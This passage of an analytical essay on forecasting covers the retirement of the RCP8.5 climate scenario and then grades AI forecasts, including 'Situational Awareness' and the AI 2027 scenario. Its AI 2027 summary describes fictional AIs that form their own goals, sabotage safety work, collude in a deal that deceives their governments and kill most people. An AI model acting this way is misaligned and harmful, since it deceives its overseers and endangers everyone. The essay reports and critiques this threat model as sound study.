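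The choice of pathways probably made the confusion worse. The team had picked four, an even number, so that nobody would treat the middle one as the best guess. But only RCP8.5 clearly represented a world without climate policy, because RCP6 could represent either a medium baseline or a world with weak policy. A researcher comparing futures with and without climate policy would naturally use RCP8.5 for the latter, even though some published baselines had emissions as low as RCP4.5's. Van Vuuren and colleagues had also warned against this comparison. Four groups had built the pathways with different models, so the gap between two pathways does not measure what policy can achieve.

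Researchers also had a good technical reason to use RCP8.5, which is that stronger warming makes its effects easier to distinguish from random weather. Suppose rainfall in some region falls by 2% for each degree of warming, and random weather blurs the estimate from a single model run by 5%. Rainfall then falls by 9% with 4.5°C of warming, nearly twice the noise, but by only 4% with 2°C, which is less than the noise. Averaging runs divides the noise by the square root of their number, so a researcher would need about five runs at 2°C to see the effect as clearly as in one run at 4.5°C, and computing time is expensive. The finding of 2% per degree is useful whichever path emissions take. But when a researcher reported a 9% fall in rainfall by 2100, readers could assume that RCP8.5 was the expected future, because there were no published probabilities to correct them.

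For a few years the data seemed to support that reading. Global emissions had risen by 30% in the decade before 2011, and they roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. But the four pathways had barely separated by then, so the match was weak evidence of which one the world would follow. Later claims that history was tracking *The Limits to Growth* had a similar weakness. Emissions growth then flattened, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5.

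### Criticism from inside the field

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, of the University of British Columbia, argued that the return to coal in RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely" and questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it. Riahi's team had said that their scenario used more fossil fuel than people could then extract, so the critics were disputing an openly stated assumption.

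In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters took the argument to a wider audience in *Nature*, asking colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as "the most likely outcome". They added that there was a case for limiting warming even if the alternative was less than 5°C. By then modellers had replaced RCP8.5 with SSP5-8.5, which had similar forcing and a new economic storyline, and the IPCC's 2021 report used it as the top of its range. Schmidt thinks updating a set of scenarios should not take ten years, and that modellers could do it annually if funders made it a priority.

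Schmidt also defends high-end scenarios. In its last assessment, the IPCC described a world at 3°C or 4°C by averaging models when each reached that temperature, and enough models got that warm only under SSP5-8.5. This is a strong reason to use the scenario, because the route by which a model reaches 4°C hardly matters for describing a 4°C world. Schmidt also points out that no ice-sheet model in one comparison melted Greenland as fast as it is really melting, even with RCP8.5's warming, so an exaggerated input might give a more realistic result. This argument is weaker because it relies on two errors cancelling out, and they may not cancel elsewhere.

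Roger Pielke Jr., a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute and the scenario's most persistent critic, does not want to ban extreme cases either. He wrote in a comment under Schmidt's post that they have "plenty of legitimate scientific uses." The two sides mostly disagree about how often researchers misused RCP8.5 and why the misuse took so long to stop.

### From Project 2025 to Trump's post

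Politicians on the American right took up the criticism well before climate modellers retired the scenario. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation published Project 2025, a plan for a second Trump presidency, which called on the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios, including those based on RCP8.5". In May 2025 a White House order on "gold-standard science" listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science.

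The order described RCP8.5 as a worst case that assumed more coal than people could recover, and said scientists had warned that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading". Both points closely follow criticism researchers made in 2017 and 2020. But the order accused agencies only of using RCP8.5 to study the effects of a "higher" warming scenario, the use its makers intended. The complaint would have been fair if an agency had presented RCP8.5 as likely, but the passage gives no example.

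In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (April 2026), Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They wrote that emissions as high as SSP5-8.5's "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They defined "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood, and called this a subjective judgement.

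On 16 May Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" and wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG!" He presumably meant the IPCC, which had made no such admission. The new paper came from researchers working under a different body, the World Climate Research Programme. The IPCC replied that it does not run models or own any scenarios. This is true, but it had asked for the set of pathways that includes RCP8.5, held the 2007 meeting at which experts chose the four forcing levels, and relied on RCP8.5 and its successor in two major reports.

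"Wrong" also poorly describes what the paper said. RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, and governments have since adopted some, so a departure from the scenario is not a failed prediction. The more serious criticism, which Trump did not mention in his post, is that the scenario was implausible even for a world without climate policy.

Several publications repeated his version. *The Australian* wrote that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts", though the modellers had been holding webinars and inviting public comments on the new scenarios since 2023. *National Review* announced that "Science Has Spoken Against Climate Alarmism", according to *The New Republic*, a left-leaning magazine. *The New Republic* also described an advertisement that a coal and utility industry group ran in 1991, twenty years before RCP8.5 existed, with the words "Doomsday is cancelled. Again."

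### The replacement scenarios

The modellers released the final emissions data on 1 September 2026. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) estimates the warming in each scenario by running the data through a simple climate model. Results from the full climate models will come later.

| Scenario | What it assumes | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back existing climate policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
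| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-low | High emissions until mid-century, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-to-low | Medium emissions until 2040, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Policies likely to keep warming below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | A return towards 1.5°C after a larger overshoot | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
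| Very low | A return towards 1.5°C after the smallest plausible overshoot | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The same simple model gives about 4.6°C for SSP5-8.5. The highest scenarios in the previous three generations all produced between 4.6°C and 4.9°C, so this is the first time the top of the range has fallen. It also fell further than the April paper suggested. *RCP8.5*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports Pielke's calculation that cumulative emissions were 41% lower than in SSP5-8.5 in the placeholder version of High and 53% lower in the final version.

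The best case is also gone, because no scenario now stays below 1.5°C throughout the century. Van Vuuren told Harvey (2026, *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*) that "we are in a much worse situation than we were 15 years ago". Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* reports that even with a lower ceiling on emissions, the High scenario could still pass 4°C by 2100 if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

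The new names are much easier to understand than "SSP5-8.5", but one of them, Medium, may cause a new misunderstanding. The 2011 team deliberately avoided a middle scenario. The makers of the new set say that nobody should consider Medium the most likely scenario, but they again decline to give probabilities, because the methods for estimating them require judgements that researchers in the field don't agree on. Many readers will probably treat Medium as the best guess anyway, which would be odd because it assumes that policies won't change for 75 years.

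### Progress, or an error from the start?

Chris Smith, who co-wrote the April paper, says that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 but that people have since made it implausible. *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (King, 2026) gives the same explanation in the rest of its title, "because action is making a difference". If they are right, RCP8.5 was partly a warning that helped prevent the future it described, and its makers had stated in advance the condition it depended on. This explanation still needs evidence that the action was big enough to have that effect.

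Hausfather and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the drop in projected warming was real. The new Medium scenario has about 1.7°C less warming in 2100 than RCP8.5, but RCP8.5 was warmer than the average baseline, which gave about 3.5°C. The provisional version of Medium gave 2.8°C. By this estimate, policy and cheaper technology have reduced expected warming by about 0.7°C. The other 1.0°C comes from treating RCP8.5, a 90th-percentile scenario, as the baseline.

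The 0.7°C figure depends on whether the average baseline was reasonable, and Pielke thinks it wasn't. A reader's comment under Schmidt's post quotes him arguing that all the scenarios of that period shared "a single point of failure", the assumption that the world would return to coal. If he is right, 3.5°C was too high and the real progress is smaller. Hausfather and colleagues mention an error in the other direction. Their baselines come from a database published in 2022, which already included some of the fall in clean energy costs, so the true figure could be larger. Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses national policies, lowered its projection by 1.0°C between 2015 and 2026, but that drop could reflect real progress or the correction of a forecasting mistake.

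*Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (Pielke, 2026) traces the mistake to the first IPCC report in 1990. Jesse Ausubel, who reviewed that report, objected that its business-as-usual scenario reversed a long trend. Carbon released per unit of energy had been falling since at least 1900, without any climate policy, as people moved to cleaner fuels. A baseline in which it rises again therefore assumes that technology goes backwards. The IPCC did not accept the criticism.

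Ausubel's argument is a good reason to have doubted RCP8.5, in which coal grows much faster than total energy use. But by Pielke's own figures, the decline in carbon per unit of energy slowed from 0.4% a year between 1900 and 1990 to about 0.2% a year between 1990 and 2024. In 2011, after a decade of rapid growth in coal, a modeller could reasonably have feared that the decline was ending, but it was a much bigger assumption that coal would keep growing for another ninety years.

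Even Hausfather and colleagues accept that a tripling of emissions "may never have been particularly plausible", a view closer to Pielke's than to Smith's. The April paper's phrase "have become implausible" therefore seems too generous to the old scenario. The paper's reasons are all changes that happened after 2011, so a reader would not learn that the coal assumption had been doubtful from the start.

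### After the September data

On 22 September Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells published an opinion article in *The New York Times* about the new scenarios. They acknowledged that the modellers were phasing out RCP8.5, but wrote that the warming that people call the worst case "remains very much on the table". They said that under current policies the world has about a 25% chance of passing 4°C of warming by 2150.

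Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, criticizes the High scenario as RCP8.5 brought back with a later end date. By 2150 the High scenario has almost the same cumulative emissions as RCP8.5 had by 2100. Energy models produced the new pathways only up to 2100, and simple rules extend them after that. The April paper describes these extensions as "decoupled" from the energy models because the economy is too uncertain that far ahead. Pielke is right that this makes them a poor basis for estimating odds for 2150. But he also says the article gives a 75% chance of 3°C "this century", when the passage he quotes gives about even odds by 2100 and a 75% chance by 2150.

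His complaint about the article's wording is better. The article called the new results a "round of forecasts", but four months earlier Hausfather had co-written the reply to Trump in *Factcheck*, which told readers that such scenarios "are not predictions or forecasts". Scientists who use whichever word suits the occasion can hardly expect the public to distinguish scenarios from forecasts.

The two sides disagree less about High itself. Pielke calls its coal use, which reaches 1.5 times the 2025 level by 2100, extreme and unlikely but plausible. He is more doubtful about its assumption that energy stops getting cleaner after 2050.

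Banks and insurers had used the old high-end scenarios as their stress case, according to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026). This was a proper use of RCP8.5, because a stress test is supposed to use a bad outcome. But Schmidt says that banks and consultants also treated such projections as predictions, and that people planning for climate change often assumed one pathway was the most likely. Those who relied on the scenarios as forecasts have more reason to feel misled.

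### Trust and policy

Nobody in this dispute has produced good evidence that RCP8.5 changed how much the public trusts climate scientists. The Competitive Enterprise Institute says the scenario supported the idea of a climate "crisis", and The New Republic describes the right's celebrations, but neither cites a survey. Even with a good survey, the effect of the scenario's retirement would be hard to separate from the effect of the president's account of it. The New Republic suggests that few people had known about the dispute over RCP8.5.

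The 2025 order is the clearest sign of an effect on policy because it named RCP8.5. But the order came eleven months before the April paper, so the scenario's retirement cannot have prompted it. The administration was already hostile to climate regulation, and the misuse of RCP8.5 gave it a legitimate scientific criticism to quote rather than a motive.

Larger effects could follow. The Competitive Enterprise Institute claims that RCP8.5 "misinformed" many costly regulations, though it does not name one. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, told The New Republic that opponents might now try to discredit every paper that used the scenario, including studies that support existing climate rules. Many of those studies would survive a fair review, because a finding about what happens at 3°C of warming does not depend on how soon the world gets there, but an estimate of the damage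 by 2100 would need recalculating.

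## Two AI forecasts that made their authors' names: What 2026 Looks Like and Situational Awareness

Most of the forecasts described so far gave critics something to quote, but two forecasts about AI made their authors known for being right. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about the next five years. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired two months earlier, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page argument about the next ten. These texts brought both men's later claims a much larger audience, so it matters how much forecasting skill the texts show.

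### A story about the years to 2026

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on. He called it the most realistic story he could manage, but he fully expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from it. ChatGPT would not be released for another fifteen months, and the language models of the time mostly just continued the text a user gave them.

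| Claim, with its date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI hype is "insane", and revenue repays training costs within about a year (2023) | Largely right |
| The largest training run takes about 5×10^25 calculations (2024) | Close. Grok-2, for example, took about 3×10^25 |
| The hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly (2024) | Wrong |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | Wrong. The shortage got worse |
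| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls (2024) | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| Developers make models run for longer instead of making them bigger (2025) | Largely right |
| AI masters the board game Diplomacy, and the same methods produce useful assistants (2025–2026) | The assistants came on time, but by another route |
| AI propaganda surges, and the internet splits into political territories (2024–2026) | Mostly did not happen |

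The best of these claims is probably the one about running models for longer. Kokotajlo imagined models writing notes to themselves, and "bureaucracies" in which several models work on one task and check each other. Developers now call these chains of thought and agents. He told Collier (2026) in an interview for Asterisk magazine, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

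He expected assistants to learn from games, but companies trained language models on problems in maths, coding and web research. He was also too cautious in places. Relying on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he wrote that by 2025 a large model would need a tenth of the computing it had needed in 2020. A retrospective quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* puts the improvement in algorithms at 200% a year, which would have cut the requirement more than 200-fold.

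The story's political predictions were much less accurate. In the story, campaigns use AI persuasion heavily before "Harris' election" in 2024, but Donald Trump won that election. The story also has the Mormons building a separate internet for conservative Christians by 2026, with its own email and payment systems. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but also that AI propaganda might be having the full effect he predicted without anyone noticing. That is possible, but nobody can score a prediction if it could come true without being noticed.

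### Who did the scoring

The fullest evaluation is Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Spicer found 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 of them right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. He found the forecast less accurate for later years, with 7 of 9 claims right for 2022 but 7 of 16 for 2024.

Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the claims were also very vague, such as "The hype is building". Spicer and Collier even disagreed about the story's prediction for the size of AI models in 2024, "We don't see anything substantially bigger". Spicer listed it among the most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

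None of the graders was entirely independent. Spicer changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, although Lifland did not check every claim or endorse every score. Kokotajlo graded himself for Asterisk, under questioning. The most generous verdict, "He got it all right", came from Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*. Alexander immediately listed exceptions, including the missing propaganda. He also said the story came out two years before ChatGPT, overstating the gap by nine months.

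### How the story became a credential

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the story appeared, when only its claims about 2022 could have begun to come true. Alexander presents the hire as a sign that others had noticed Kokotajlo's accuracy, but if the story helped him get the job, OpenAI must have been impressed mainly by his reasoning.

Kokotajlo's forecasting record mattered more in 2025, when his new team published *AI 2027*. The summary on its website lists "previous forecasting successes" among what informed the scenario. Kokotajlo's own introduction opens with the 2021 post, and a video for a general audience by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, mentions the post right after introducing him. Few of these viewers will have read it, so most had to take its accuracy on trust.

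Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" became widely known only after much of it had come true, when its errors were easy to excuse. Ehrlich, by contrast, had millions of readers before the famines he predicted failed to occur.

### Skill, luck and forgotten misses

If enough people write forecasts, some will be right by luck. Suppose an informed author with no special skill has a 5% chance of writing a story as accurate as Kokotajlo's. The chance that at least one author succeeds is 23% if five try and 92% if fifty try. Kokotajlo says such detailed stories are rare, and he challenged critics to produce a more accurate one that they had written in 2021. Luck among many rival stories is therefore a fairly weak explanation of his accuracy.

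Survivorship bias better explains the reputations of AI forecasters in general than those of scenario writers, because many more people make short predictions than write whole scenarios. *2025 in AI predictions* lists some short predictions that failed. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set in mathematics, during 2025. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own project would have human-level AI, by his definition, by the end of the year. People soon forget misses like these, so the forecasters the public hears about are disproportionately those who were right.

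Counting hits also overstates the evidence for Kokotajlo's skill. If each hit were twice as likely from an unusually skilled forecaster as from an ordinary informed one, ten independent hits would favour skill by about 1,000 to 1. But many of his hits follow from one correct idea, that language models would keep improving and companies would turn them into products. If all ten depended on that idea, they would favour skill by only about 2 to 1. The actual ratio is somewhere in between, because that idea alone does not imply his correct prediction that models would write notes to themselves.

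On LessWrong, Thane (2025) asked whether Kokotajlo had been unusually good at predicting or had just paid attention to the right things before others did. Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought his story "about right" in 2021. He added that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to notice the right things early and then make basic extrapolations. This is a good defence of his judgement in 2021, but his advantage over other forecasters should be smaller now that investors and journalists watch the same trends.

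*What 2026 looks like* also stops before 2027. In a later note under the story, Kokotajlo wrote that AI takes over in his unfinished chapter on that year, which he left out because he found it difficult to write. He thought many readers who expected such things to be decades away had found the story plausible without seeing where it led. Graders have therefore scored only the years of fairly ordinary progress. *AI 2027* covers about two such years, then an explosive acceleration that Kokotajlo considers harder to predict.

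### Does technical skill carry over to politics?

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the technical claims in Kokotajlo's story held up but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Forecasters could predict technical progress by extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph and taking the result seriously, even when it sounded like science fiction. But they have no such graph for how voters will react to job losses or whether the US and China will negotiate. Nardo thinks such questions will increasingly determine how AI turns out.

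The pattern holds, but less neatly than Nardo's lists suggest. Nardo counts the forecast that chatbots would talk about their feelings, and that companies would control what they say, as a mostly technical success. It was at least as much a cultural forecast, and Kokotajlo called it only "partly right". The political forecast of export controls came true, though the controls came earlier than in the story. The errors about chip factories and fading hype had little to do with politics.

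A larger set of predictions weakly supports the same conclusion. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, analysed the 59 it had made from 2018 to 2024. With half credit for partial hits, it scored 75% on industry and 63% on research but only 38% on geopolitics. However, it scored 67% on policy, and only four predictions were about geopolitics.

The 2021 story is therefore a good reason to take Kokotajlo seriously about what AI systems will be able to do in the next few years. It is a much weaker reason to believe him about how presidents or Chinese officials will respond, and *AI 2027* makes both kinds of claim. When Collier asked how much his record should increase her trust in him in general, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

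### Situational Awareness

In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner based his central claim on trends. Computing power for training was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together these made a gain of about tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold in four years. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can work by itself.

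"Situational Awareness" compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler. It argued that another jump of that size would make artificial general intelligence (AGI) "strikingly plausible" by 2027, with AGI meaning models that could do the work of an AI researcher. The step from high-schooler to researcher is the weakest part of the argument, because even if past trends continue exactly, we can't tell from them how much computing that step would take.

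| Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI spending rivals the US defence budget by 2027 | Came true early |
| AI outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks | True of many tasks |
| Open-source AI falls well behind | Wrong so far. The best open models are months behind |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Undecided |
| The US government runs an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Undecided. There is none yet |
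| Superintelligence arrives by about 2030 | Undecided |

The essay's most important claims are still undecided, but journalists have already begun to treat it as vindicated. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a *New Yorker* article in which Stephen Witt lists four of the essay's predictions, including the first two in the table, and writes, "All this has occurred". The other two are that Chinese spies would target AI companies and that traditional software firms would struggle. These are real successes, and the spending forecast was especially bold, but a list of successes alone can't show how accurate the essay was.

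The error about open-source AI also matters for Aschenbrenner's policy advice. He wanted AI companies to guard their secrets closely so that the US would keep its lead over China. If Chinese companies can release nearly equivalent models within months, secrecy would preserve that lead for much less time than he assumed.

### What readers counted as a hit

Because Kokotajlo had called "What 2026 Looks Like" a story that was sure to go wrong, Spicer was surprised that more than half of its claims were completely right, and few people blamed Kokotajlo for wrongly predicting a Mormon internet. Readers who excuse the misses because it was only a story should also give less credit for the hits, but many of the people who later promoted it did not discount the hits.

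Situational Awareness was an argument, so readers could judge it by whether its trends continued, long before its dates arrived. Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" is also very hard to refute. He can say it was plausible even if AGI doesn't arrive by then, and he will surely get credit for predicting it if it does.

Retellings did not always keep the qualification. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) kept the phrase and stated that none of this was "set in stone". But Cassidy (2026), in another *New Yorker* article, *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?*, described the essay as asserting that AI would reach human level in 2027, at least in the Chinese translation.

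### The investment fund

Aschenbrenner launched an AI investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund shared the essay's name and bought shares in companies that supply the AI industry, such as chipmakers and data-centre operators. This was a conflict of interest, because anyone the essay persuaded to buy such shares would help raise their price. Unlike most forecasters, he also stood to lose a great deal if he was wrong.

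The essay found an academic audience, and Aschenbrenner discussed it with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson at a Stanford Digital Economy Lab seminar that September. But its influence is easiest to see in finance. In the CNBC article *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, Son (2026) calls the essay "required reading" in Silicon Valley and describes followers searching the filings of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund for shares to buy. Just before the fund crashed, Pucker (2026) wrote in *Das nächste KI-Wunderkind* of a personality cult around Aschenbrenner on Wall Street, where people were calling him a prophet.

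In July 2026 AI shares fell and the fund lost 67% of its value. It had reportedly invested about four dollars for every dollar of its clients' money, and at that ratio a 17% fall in the shares would cause such a loss. The fund had to sell most of its shares to a rival at a discount. It had gained 439% before the crash, so even after losing 65% over the third quarter, it was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September.

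Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, argues that the fund failed because of poor risk management and that its founder may well be right about AI. Cassidy treated the crash as a sign of deeper trouble in the AI boom. Stanciuc has the better case, since a month of falling share prices is very weak evidence about whether machines will be able to do research in 2027. The fund's earlier gains are weak evidence for the same reason. They showed that investors had come to share Aschenbrenner's enthusiasm for the companies he backed, which could have happened whether or not AGI was close. Like the outcome of Simon's bet with Ehrlich, the fund's results depended on prices that were only loosely connected to the main disagreement.

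Aschenbrenner seems to have kept his audience after the crash. That November, the *Fortune* article *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026) relayed his advice to his sisters to study the classics. According to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, his fund still managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. His wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

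On 24 November he sent his investors a letter of more than 160 pages, which soon leaked. It predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026). This is about two years earlier than the essay suggested. If Dina's account is accurate, Aschenbrenner now says superintelligence will happen, not just that it is plausible.

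## AI 2027: its title, its framing and its readers

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, the sequel to his 2021 story. *AI 2027* describes in about 50 pages how an AI company automates its own research and may lose control of the result (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Eli Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote later drafts to make them livelier.

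### From coding agents to two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025 AI agents can order a burrito but fail at many longer tasks. They get better at programming, and by early 2026 AI software improves 1.5 times as fast with their help as it would with human researchers alone. In early 2027, as the agents come close to doing all of OpenBrain's coding, China steals the company's best model. Each generation of AI then helps build a better one, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

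By then the AIs have goals of their own. Researchers find signs that they are sabotaging safety work, and someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down, and the scenario has an ending for each result. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. Robots build factories that build more robots, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal that only appears to serve their governments, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain takes a few extra months, switches to a safer design and gets AI that does what its makers want.

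Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. They also tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but could not find one they considered politically plausible.

Five supporting papers cover computing power, timelines (when AI will automate coding), takeoff (how fast AI will go from there to superintelligence), the AIs' goals, and security. The story draws directly on the work on computing and goals. The timelines and takeoff papers came later, and Lifland said they mainly explained the authors' reasoning, because changing the story's dates would have taken too much work.

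### A best guess

On the front page of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors called the scenario their "best guess" and wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They said it was not a recommendation. They had run about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and had received comments from more than 100 people, but they called the task impossible and compared it to predicting a third world war. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in 2026 that the scenario was a forecast in that each step was the team's best guess at what would most likely happen next. Ehrlich had called his scenarios "just possibilities", but Kokotajlo and his co-authors cannot say afterwards that theirs was only a story.

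AI 2027 leaves out shocks that are individually unlikely. Most of them would slow AI down, so its authors expected superintelligence to arrive later than it does in the scenario. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and a wave of public unrest. If each has an independent 30% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 66%.

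They were also unsure of many details. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs develop in the story. He puts the chance that an AI that had escaped human control would kill everyone at less than half, although in the race ending it kills nearly everyone.

The team's bets show that they expected little accuracy. The researcher Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate by April 2028 than Kokotajlo's 2021 story. Kulveit would pay $800 if wrong and win $100 if right, so the team needed only an 11% chance of matching the earlier story's accuracy to break even. In their own post about the bet, the team complained that they were "basically giving money away".

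### The year in the title

When Lifland began the first draft, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but he still considered 2027 the single most likely year.

| Estimate around the launch | Year |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence in the story | End of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's mode | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 |
| Other team members' medians | Late 2020s or early 2030s |

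AI 2027 disclosed in the first footnote on its front page, which a commenter quotes under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, that the story showed "something like our mode" and that the authors' median was "somewhat longer", but it gave no year for the median. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about one chance in five that things would go at least that fast. The front page called the same story a best guess. Both descriptions can be true, because the most likely single path can still be unlikely, but few readers will work that out for themselves.

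Kokotajlo later explained that the team had considered moving everything back a year but decided against it because it would have taken a lot of time and hardly changed the story's implications. Alexander said it would be "annoying to change". They were right that a one-year delay makes little difference to the warning, but it does affect when people will decide that the warning was false.

The team held a survey to choose the title. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", which echoed his 2021 post. He now thinks that, of his top three, only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than *AI 2027*. Lifland told AXRP that the name made people focus on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median.

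On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were later. The note moved the footnote's main point into the text, where it would have done more good at the launch, almost eight months earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for longer than almost anyone, made the harshest comment on the title. He wrote that when he saw it, he thought the team was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains, but he didn't tell them because he didn't expect them to listen. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have picked another title if he had objected. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have made a mistake.

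Another commenter thought the title hardly mattered. If AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the authors, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped. This is a good argument against worrying about a year or two, but a weaker defence of putting any year in the title, since readers could have tested the forecast against the dates inside. Others replied that no other title would have attracted as much attention, which may be true. Since 2027 has not begun, nobody can yet say how much the title will hurt the field's credibility.

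Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicted the backlash within a week of the launch. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he wrote that people would look back and think the story too fast because it left out some unlikely event that did happen. He pointed out that prediction markets on AGI had the same shape as the authors' forecasts, with a peak around 2027 and a median in 2031. He saw no way to avoid the backlash but wished the authors had predicted it more visibly.

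If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, people who saw only the title will probably feel much more misled than those who read the footnote or Alexander's post.

### The criticism of the timeline model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines paper. The paper estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply. One of its two methods used the "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that this horizon was doubling at a roughly steady pace. The paper gave about 40% weight to steady doubling and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

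Titotal's main objection was to this second curve. It starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. Because each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings together take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon therefore hardly matters. The table shows how long AI would take to reach tasks of ten working years, Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder, without the speedup from AI helping with research.

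| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | About 16 | 6 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | About 52 | 20 years | 3.7 years |

On the faster curve, an AI with a horizon 60 billion times shorter would reach the threshold only about eight months later. Peter Johnson, an earlier critic, had joked that even "a sloth with an abacus" would get to AGI within a few years. The AI Futures Project replied that the curve was a quick approximation of the recent trend, and that nobody should apply it to a sloth. That is fair, since a curve can be useful over a short range even if it gives absurd results outside it. But because the starting horizon makes so little difference, the result depends heavily on the 10%, which the authors had simply chosen, at first without any allowance for uncertainty.

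AI 2027 forecasts accelerating growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and there was a reason to expect some acceleration. Going from tasks that take people 100 years to tasks that take 1,000 years probably requires fewer new skills than going from one day to ten. This makes a faster-than-steady curve plausible, but doesn't establish how much faster. Titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the existing data, and their forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

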